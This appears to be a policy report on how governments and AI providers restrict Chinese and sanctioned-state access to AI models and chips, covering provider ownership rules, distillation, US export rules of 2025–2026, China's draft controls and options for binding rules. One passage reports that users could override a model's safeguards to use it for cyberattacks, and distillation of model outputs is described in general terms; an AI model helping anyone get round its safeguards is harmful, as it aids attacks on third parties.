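John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance, and the committee asked the company for a briefing. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), does not suggest that a sale would be illegal. He based his objection on Microsoft's reputation and its contracts with the Pentagon.

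OpenAI had meanwhile shown that it would drop a customer because of its owner. On 28 August OpenAI (2026) announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a maker of programming software, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it. OpenAI proposed to end the service on 12 November, giving the longest notice its contract provided for. It said that Musk's companies had violated contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI could say that it was judging the owner's record rather than its nationality. But Alibaba-linked users also had a record by then, and OpenAI had suspended them for it without adopting a rule for Chinese-owned companies in general.

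Safeguards against distillation seem to have had more effect than the country rules. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. This is one anonymous account, and Z.ai did not immediately comment. The safeguards were also far from complete. According to an October report, DeepSeek and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, were training new models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

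### Why refused customers go elsewhere

A customer cut off by one provider loses only the difference between that provider's model and the best one it can still get. If Anthropic refuses ByteDance and Microsoft sells it OpenAI's models, ByteDance may have to rewrite some software and use a model that suits it less well. Anthropic loses all the revenue, which goes to a competitor that also gains some of the means to improve its next model.

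A single provider's refusal therefore works poorly as a denial sanction unless its model is much better than the alternatives. Claude seems to have been better for some purposes. ByteDance could lawfully buy OpenAI's models through Azure, yet it reportedly reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions. Its engineers evidently did not regard the two as interchangeable, so Anthropic's rule probably inconvenienced them but fell far short of denying them access.

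Voluntary rules are unlikely to become uniform without outside help. Each provider gains more from a strict rule if its rivals have one too, but a rival that stays lax can take the customers it refuses. Anthropic has accepted the loss of business and lobbied for stronger export controls, which would also apply to its competitors, while Microsoft has taken the business. Distillation weakens the incentive to stay lax a little, because it gives every maker its own reason to refuse customers who copy its models. But it gives makers little reason to refuse Chinese companies that pay and do not copy.

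### If every closed provider complied

If every company selling access to closed models, whose files they keep private, had cut off an engineering firm in a sanctioned state on 3 December 2026, the firm could still have used open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so their makers cannot withdraw them. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was then about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The firm would have had roughly the equivalent of the best closed model available in early September. If the gap stayed the same, it would get the equivalent of December's best model in March 2027.

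| Who refuses the firm | Best model still open to it | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic only | OpenAI's or Google's, through a foreign subsidiary | Claude |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Microsoft | OpenAI's models, through Azure | Claude, and direct dealings with OpenAI |
| Every closed provider | The best open-weight model | About three months of progress |

The first two rows apply to a Chinese-owned firm. A Russian one would also have to deal with EU sanctions.

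Companies already use open-weight models in their ordinary business. Airbnb, the American home-rental company, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It has no agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba could not cut Airbnb off. Z.ai used this as a selling point in June 2026, days after Anthropic had switched off its two newest models under the government's order. In a post quoted by Fortune, Z.ai wrote that some leading models "can suddenly become unavailable".

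The three-month figure leaves out several things that matter to the engineering firm.

A benchmark score combines many tests, so a model can be three months behind on average and much further behind at the work the firm needs. The firm would also have to run the model itself or find someone to run it. The largest open-weight models need many advanced chips, which a sanctioned state may lack. Renting them abroad is becoming harder for Chinese companies because a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for access to large amounts of computing power. Changing models also takes time. The American delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it might need six months to replace a single Chinese model built into a larger system. For a firm in that position, switching would take longer than the three-month average gap between the models.

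The figure also describes the gap while the closed models were still for sale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the China committee, found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from capabilities extracted from American ones. The committees' Republican chairmen were campaigning for American alternatives to Chinese models, which is a reason to be cautious about "much", though the delay to GLM-5.5 also supports the finding. If every closed provider refused Chinese users and could enforce the refusal, Chinese developers would lose a source of training data, and the gap might widen with each release.

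How far it would widen is unknown. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The company said a new design let this model match others three or four times as large. Chinese developers clearly have ideas of their own, and complete compliance would probably slow them but not stop them.

The calculation suits some sanctioned states better than others. China makes the leading open-weight models, so what matters for China is how fast its own companies can improve. Russia and Iran would depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their model weights. They could keep the models they had already downloaded, but couldn't be sure of getting the next version.

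### The record of earlier AI pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, also made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, covering areas such as safety testing and protecting unreleased models from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half.

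The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company was keeping its promise, as with Polaroid's. It does not prove that the company broke the promise, because a company could guard its weights well and publish nothing about it. Theft of the weights would also weaken companies' limits on which countries may use their models, because the thief would no longer need an account.

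In February 2025, Google deleted a list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had published the list in 2018 as part of its AI principles, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies a year before Google deleted its list.

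Google could keep this promise on its own. It kept the list for almost seven years, then removed it by editing a web page. Some employees objected, but no court or regulator had any say.

When Anthropic introduced its ownership rule later in 2025, it gave a reason similar to Google's for dropping the weapons pledge. Both companies appealed to the interests of democracies competing with authoritarian states. So far, the limits on Chinese customers have mostly become tighter. They protect the providers from distillation and are popular in Washington. The weapons pledge had neither advantage, and it was an obstacle to Google's business with a large customer, the American military.

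## Government orders on access to AI, 2025 to 2026

John Moolenaar could only criticise Microsoft's sales to ByteDance, because no American law forbade them. Selling the same service to Iran or North Korea would be illegal.

### Embargoes and export licences

The US Treasury's sanctions regulations forbid American companies from supplying almost any goods or services to Iran or North Korea without authorisation. A provider that sold API access to a factory in Isfahan would break the law even if its terms of service allowed the sale. Both embargoes rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also authorised the 2024 American ban on software services for Russia.

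That Act does not let the president regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or trade in "information or informational materials" such as books, films and news. A provider might try to claim the second exemption for a model's answers, but the Treasury's regulations exclude material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. Courts have sometimes read the exemption more broadly. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because its users exchanged films, photographs and news through it. Selling API access to a company looks much more like an ordinary service, so the exemption probably does not cover it.

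The Treasury has also issued standing permissions called general licences. The most relevant one for Iran, General License D-2 of September 2022, allows services that help people communicate over the internet. It lists social media, video calls, online learning and automated translation, along with cloud services that support them. A translation app built on a language model fits this list well, a general chatbot less well, and a model that a factory uses to design parts not at all. A provider gains little revenue by working out exactly which services are allowed and risks prosecution if it guesses wrong, so refusing the whole country is easier.

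Export licensing is a separate body of law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control particular goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

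In January 2009 BIS advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014. It took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server without downloading it, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent remote access to chips that no one could lawfully ship to it.

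### The AI Diffusion Rule

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, pointed out the weakness of controlling only chip shipments. Unlike a missile, he said, an AI chip can be useful to someone who has never physically had it, because "you can dial in remotely".

The Biden administration tried to deal with this in January 2025, in its last days, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its three tiers of countries. Close allies would have had almost free access to the chips, arms-embargoed countries none, and the countries in between limited access. BIS also added the first American export control on AI models themselves, which covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. It applied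 to copies of the files, not to use of a model over the internet.

Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. It formally repealed the rule 18 months later. In the meantime, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure whether the parts that restated earlier guidance still applied. The rule was legally binding and carried penalties, but in practice it constrained companies little more than the Gleneagles Agreement had constrained rugby unions.

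### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models, without a licence. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline. A partial release followed on 26 June, and on 30 June the department lifted the licence requirement.

The department had targeted foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too, probably because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A provider can estimate a customer's location from their internet connection and look up who owns a company, but neither shows the user's citizenship. A rule based on nationality works in a weapons laboratory, where the employer has seen everyone's passport, but is much harder to apply to an internet service. Anthropic would have needed to check every user's identity before restoring anyone's access.

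The Commerce Department imposed the order, Anthropic complied and the department withdrew it, all within one month. The EU's ban on business software for Russia gave suppliers three months just to wind up existing contracts. Two things probably account for the difference. The department was dealing with one company and two products, and it can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without drafting a general rule, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022 over sales of its best AI chips to China. A hosted model is also unusually easy to withdraw, whereas Polaroid could not have recalled film that was already in Pretoria.

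The order mostly hurt the wrong people. Anthropic already refused customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so apart from those who had evaded its terms, the order newly shut out only people and organizations in countries on good terms with the United States, such as British hospitals and Japanese carmakers, and foreigners living in the United States.

The order probably did not deny a hostile state anything important. A laboratory that wanted Fable 5 could wait a few weeks or use another company's model. The episode is better evidence of what the government could do in an emergency, when a few weeks might matter.

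The Commerce Department's order also shows that a binding rule may not last. It was in force for less than a month, while Anthropic's voluntary ownership rule had been in place since the previous September and Google had kept its voluntary weapons pledge for almost seven years. The department could end its order as easily as Google had ended its pledge by editing a web page.

### The November 2026 rule

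In August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to the loophole. On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), which took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule applies at once, and the agency collects comments afterwards.

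BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the supply of chips and does not ban renting as such. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". This is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

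The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Small Chinese customers can still rent chips under this limit, but it is low by the standards of companies that train leading models. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, opened a data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s.

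BIS counts "linked" data centres together if their operator has networked them to work as one. Suppose an operator has 400 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and 400 in Singapore, all serving a company in Shenzhen. Each site has a TPP of about 6.3 million, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.6 million and the supplier needs a licence.

A customer is classified by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not by the location of its office, so Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. This resembles Anthropic's ownership rule, but BIS had used a headquarters test for chip exports since November 2023, as it reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Applying the test to remote customers was new in November.

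Some features of the November rule close gaps like those in the American computer controls of 1978. The Reagan administration later loosened those controls to allow some American parts in foreign-made systems, but the November rule has no such exception. A controlled chip stays controlled inside a foreign-made server, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later decides to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, although the original sale was lawful.

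But the requirement still depends on what the supplier knows, as it did in 1978. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. A Chinese company that rents through a front company has a strong reason to hide the connection, as Polaroid's distributor did.

Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat to withhold future chips suits operators who already have current ones. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made "contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

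The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, from which BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Customers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The rule tightens BIS's checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights (ECCN 4E091).

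Removing the weights control changed little in practice, since nobody had ever enforced it. But the United States no longer has a general export control specifically for the weights of closed models. If an American developer wanted to install its weights in a data centre in Singapore, the main export-law issues would now be the chips there and who the customer was.

### Whether the rule covers an API

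The November rule does not, on its face, require a licence for selling access to a model through an API. Its data-centre control applies only to the movement of chips and related software and technology. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. Its summary exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies but does not mention chatbots or APIs. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) used a headline about "American AI technology", a broader category than the rule regulates.

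This rule therefore does not appear to require a licence for the sales to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that caused the row in July, or for ByteDance's purchases through Microsoft.

The control may cover some use of hosted models, because it applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a company. When ByteDance sends a question to a model in a Malaysian data centre, chips there do work for ByteDance, even though it has not rented them and cannot choose what else they run. An operator that set aside more than 760 H100s' worth of capacity for such customers would be sensible to ask BIS whether it needed a licence. The risk would be lower for an operator that served them from the United States, because no chip has left the country. For the same reason, Chinese companies can build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman observe in *No Red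 Flags* (2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

The June order restricted the use of two models by every foreigner. The November rule applies only to companies from a list of countries, but it is much wider in scope because it restricts computing power rather than two particular models. Those companies can still buy answers from American models. The EU's sanctions on Russia go further, since they cover access to the models themselves.

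### China's draft

China's government made the same distinction a month earlier. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover a company that deployed a restricted model overseas but not one that let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

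It makes sense for both governments to treat API access differently from the transfer of model weights. An API seller keeps the model, can see how customers use it and can cut them off, whereas a buyer who has the weights can keep them for good. Both governments also want their companies to win customers abroad. The weakness of this reasoning is distillation, because a customer can train another model on the answers and so copy some of the original's ability.

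The draft matters to states that depend on Chinese open-weight models. It exempts technology that companies have already made public through open-source releases or papers, so users in Russia and Iran would keep any models they had already downloaded. New open-source exports of restricted technology would go through simplified licensing, which would give the Chinese government a say in whether future models reached these states. So far, that decision has belonged mainly to companies like Moonshot and Alibaba.

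| Measure | What it restricts | Access through an API | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US embargoes on Iran and North Korea | Almost all supply | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips, and the weights of some closed models | Not covered | Never enforced, now repealed |
| US order of June 2026 | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals | Covered | Lifted on 30 June |
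| US rule of November 2026 | Chips for data centres that supply companies from listed countries | Apparently not covered | In force |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Export of 23 AI technologies | Left out | Proposed, with advance registration already required |

### The case for the November rule

The best argument for the rule is consistency. For four years, the United States had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but allowed them to rent the same chips in other countries, an exception that is hard to defend if the original controls were worth having. BIS (2026) said it acted so that companies could not use data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

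The evidence of smuggling supports a different part of the rule. Nanos and his colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. They also note that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some gap is normal, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which the analysts think only AI servers could explain. Their conclusion is plausible, though the figures do not identify specific chips. If they are right, it makes sense to license shipments to those countries. But the evidence has little bearing on renting, which was legal and did not require moving chips into China.

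Early signs suggest that the rule has had some effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes China's model developers as under pressure from both the U.S. government and American AI companies, which are campaigning against distillation. The two measures reinforce each other, since a laboratory that cannot copy a better model needs more computing power to catch up on its own.

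### The case against it

The rule quickly imposed costs, many of them on companies outside China and the United States. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the new list. Banks have put loans on hold, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Some of the cloud business may return once BIS starts granting licences, so the total could overstate the lasting loss.

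The rule also leaves Chinese companies several ways to adapt. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models at home and run them abroad. It is easier to split the work of running a model for customers among small, separate sites, each below the threshold, than to split the work of training one. Companies could also use the exemption for recommendation systems. ByteDance can claim it for TikTok's video recommendations, and an outsider would have trouble proving that the same chips were never used for anything else.

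American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the administration reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips, close relatives of the H100, to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes "mixed signals" from that decision and Congress's growing interest in restricting remote access. Licensing sales to Chinese buyers weakens the American case for telling Malaysia that renting chips to them is dangerous.

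Another argument concerns competence. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web. BIS must interpret the threshold and decide on licences under a rule it did not draft, though that alone does not make the rule bad.

Washington has also given itself the power to punish governments that made no pledge. It can restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, tighten their chip licensing, and blacklist the people involved. African states used similar leverage over third parties before Gleneagles. Singapore and Malaysia have much to lose, so they will probably co-operate, but only as long as they believe the threat. The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule gives them some reason to wait and see.

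BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Operators therefore have to apply for licences, or cut off their Chinese customers, while the threshold could still change.

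## Rules that could bind AI companies

Suppose a Singapore software company that is 60 per cent owned by a parent company in Chengdu asks an American provider for API access. In early December 2026 no American law appears to stop the provider from agreeing, since the November rule controls chips. Anthropic would refuse because the parent owns more than half of the company, but OpenAI or Google might accept it.

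Governments could take this choice away from providers by banning the sale, requiring a licence, or making providers verify who their customers are. Providers could also make binding agreements with one another, or their home states could agree on a common rule. But existing law already offers a few ways to hold a company to its promises.

### Enforcing a pledge without new law

A provider that publicly refuses Chinese-owned customers has usually promised nothing to anyone in particular. Its terms of service let it close an account but do not oblige it to. A contract with someone who wants the refusal could create that obligation. A model maker could require every cloud company that resells its models to apply the same ownership rule, and could sue one that did not. With such a clause, OpenAI could have sued Microsoft over its sales to ByteDance instead of only complaining. Government buyers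 could also demand refusals, for example if the Pentagon bought models only from providers that refuse companies on its 1260H list. But courts normally award damages only for the loss a breach caused, and a sale to one Singapore software company might cause no measurable loss, so the contract would have to fix the damages in advance. The parties could also agree to drop the clause at any time.

A promise would bind a company more strongly if it were written into the company's charter. In 1985 two club members won the injunction against the All Blacks tour by relying on the rugby union's own rules. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, lets a shareholder ask a court to stop an act that goes beyond the powers in a company's charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and shareholders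 with a large enough stake can sue over how they do it. But a purpose such as benefiting humanity is too general to settle whether to serve a company in Singapore. The charter would have to state the refusal itself, and few boards would want that because removing it would take a shareholder vote.

Consumer-protection law covers promises to the public. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company need not promise anything, but breaking a promise it has made can count as deception. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

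The FTC can compel a company to produce records about a purely voluntary statement, and it is now using this power on AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Nobody could compel Polaroid to open its distributor's books in 1971. The FTC's power would be useful for promises that outsiders cannot check, such as those about protecting model weights.

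The FTC would find it harder to use its power over deceptive statements against a pledge about sanctioned states. A false statement is legally deceptive only if it is likely to affect a customer's decision. A customer might choose a chatbot for its privacy policy, but is unlikely to choose one because its maker turns away companies in Singapore. A defence contractor might care, so a case is conceivable. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, and nobody else can sue under the FTC Act. A company can also lawfully withdraw the promise, as Google did with its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Strict enforcement might even lead companies to make vaguer promises.

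Several American states have gone further and passed laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a growing consensus, in laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on making developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. Companies write their own frameworks, and the state can penalise those that don't follow theirs. According to ConductAtlas, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill of March 2026, would have the FTC write disclosure rules for large models and enforce them under the existing FTC Act. The bill covers training data, documentation and testing, but not who may buy the models. Legislators could add a duty to publish and follow a policy on customers' countries and owners. That would be the lightest binding rule available, and each company could still choose a lax policy.

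### Five designs compared

| Design | Who is bound | Who checks | What a breach costs | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban on named services | Every supplier under the state's jurisdiction | Sanctions officials and prosecutors | Fines or prison | Repeal, or expiry if nobody renews it |
| Licence for named models | Suppliers of those models | The licensing agency | Fines, prison or loss of export rights | The agency withdraws it, perhaps within weeks |
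| Duty to verify customers | Providers and their resellers | A regulator that inspects records | Fines for failing to check | Repeal, or lax inspection |
| Joint industry agreement | Companies that sign | The signatories | Whatever their contract provides | Signatories leave |
| Agreement among supplier states | Governments, and companies through national law | Each government | National penalties and pressure from other members | Members withdraw or lose interest |

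### A ban on named services

The nearest precedent is the EU's ban on supplying business software to Russia, which was later extended to AI models. Like the EU's other economic sanctions on Russia, the ban lapses unless all the member states renew it every six months, so it is easier to end than an ordinary statute.

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would prohibit exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there. A ban that broad would cut off Chinese hospitals as well as military laboratories. The bill has not become law.

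The wording of a ban would determine whether it stopped the Singapore sale. The EU's software rule covers organisations "established in Russia". A ban on China with the same wording would allow the sale, unless the provider suspected that the parent in Chengdu would be the main user. A ban with an ownership limit like Anthropic's would require every provider to refuse. The parent could then get under the limit by selling shares to a friendly investor, cutting its stake from 60 to 49 per cent. Legislators could respond by basing the ban on who controls the company in practice, but officials and providers would find that much harder to judge than a percentage.

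### A licence for named models

A licence requirement can take effect quickly. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it issued in response to reports that users could override Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

It is uncertain whether export law covers the use of a model over the internet, because BIS advised for years that it did not cover remote computing. The order lasted 18 days, probably too short for a court to test the question. The Remote Access Security Act would settle it by amending the 2018 export control statute to cover remote access, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that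 the bill's sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions. The House has passed the bill, and two senators, the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden, filed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would not itself require a licence for any model, but it would give BIS clear authority to require one.

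Other bills would let the government review models before release. A September 2026 Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Both measures concern a model's capabilities rather than its buyers, but an agency could use the same assessments to decide which models need a licence.

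The Singapore company could buy any unlisted model without a licence. For a listed model, the provider would have to apply for one, and the agency would count the company as Chinese if it used the headquarters test that BIS uses for chips. It might still grant the licence on conditions, such as barring the parent's staff from using the model. A company that writes booking software would probably manage with last year's model, but a Chinese AI laboratory that wanted to copy the newest one would not. For a denial sanction, licensing therefore does the least incidental harm.

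The weakness of a licensing system is that the agency can approve sales when the government changes its mind. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, estimates that American officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

### A duty to verify customers

Banks already have to identify their customers. American rules generally require them to identify anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company that opens an account, and regulators can punish a bank for poor checks. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after admitting that it had failed to guard against money laundering.

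The Biden administration proposed a similar duty for cloud companies, which would have had to determine whether foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI models, according to ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers*. The Commerce Department had not finalised the proposal when Biden left office. A House bill drafted in January 2026 would revive the idea by having the department require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Under the November rule, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies are already expected to identify the end users, as Tang notes, but API providers have no equivalent duty.

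Under such a duty, the Singapore company would have to submit its share register, and the provider would record that a Chinese parent held 60 per cent. The provider could still serve the company, because the duty would not require it to refuse anyone, so OpenAI and Anthropic could reach opposite decisions. But neither could claim not to know who owned the company, and a regulator could check whether Anthropic was applying its own ownership rule. Microsoft would have to collect the same facts about its Azure customers, so a provider that refused customers because of their ownership would no longer bear the expense of checking it while its rivals did not.

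Dishonest customers are harder to deal with. Kenyon cites a CBS News report that Nvidia kept selling its most sensitive chips to companies that looked American-owned but were under Chinese control. Users can also hide their location, and *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes a large network of servers that does this for them. The Singapore company could get around its problem by asking a local reseller with no Chinese shareholders to open the account. A verification rule would help somewhat by making that more expensive and creating a paper trail, but the paper trail could be misleading, as it was with Polaroid's distributor.

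### A joint agreement and the antitrust obstacle

If all the providers refused the same customers, none would lose business to another. But American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose. The classic example is an agreement to restrict output, and agreements to refuse particular customers are sometimes treated the same way. Each company can adopt the same policy independently, but the companies cannot agree with each other to adopt it. Anthropic's ownership rule is lawful partly because Anthropic acted alone.

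AI companies may be accused of an unlawful agreement on the basis of public statements. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to co-operate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued the companies in California, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the exchange was an unlawful agreement, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money.

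Public statements of support fall well short of a signed deal, so the case may fail, but the companies still have to defend it. If OpenAI and Google announced that they were joining Anthropic in refusing Chinese-owned customers, the Singapore company could make the same argument, and it would have lost a supplier entirely, not just waited longer for a better chatbot. Antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

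The subscribers say they do not object to AI companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, so AI companies may jointly ask Congress for a ban on Chinese customers that they could not safely agree on among themselves.

Antitrust fears already limit co-operation against distillation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust. Each company sees only its own suspicious accounts, but a customer that wants to copy American models can spread its questions across several providers.

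Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July, with bipartisan sponsors in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about listed risks, which include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that poses a significant threat to national security. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release or use without approval, if they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase such risks overall.

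The bill forbids boycotts under its information-sharing clause but does not repeat the ban for agreements to limit a model's use. Companies could therefore argue that the bill protects a joint refusal to serve Chinese-owned customers, but they might well lose. The bill allows other purposes only if they are "insubstantial", and a court could find that Anthropic's was not, since it gave competition from Chinese companies as one reason for its ownership rule. Companies would also struggle to show that refusing a maker of booking software reduced a threat to national security.

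Agreements against copying would be easier to defend. Providers could exchange details of fraudulent accounts, or limit each new model to trusted partners for some weeks, so that nobody could distil a model from whichever company released first. The Singapore company would have to wait along with everyone else. A provider could leave either kind of agreement, because the bill would protect the companies from lawsuits but give nobody new power to enforce their promises.

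There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In April 2014 federal agencies announced that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of information about cyberattacks, but some companies remained nervous until Congress wrote the protection into law in December 2015. The *Just Security* contributors worked on the new proposal through the Law Reform Institute, so they are advocates, but their comparison is sound. Agency guidance would not have prevented a private suit like the one subscribers filed in September.

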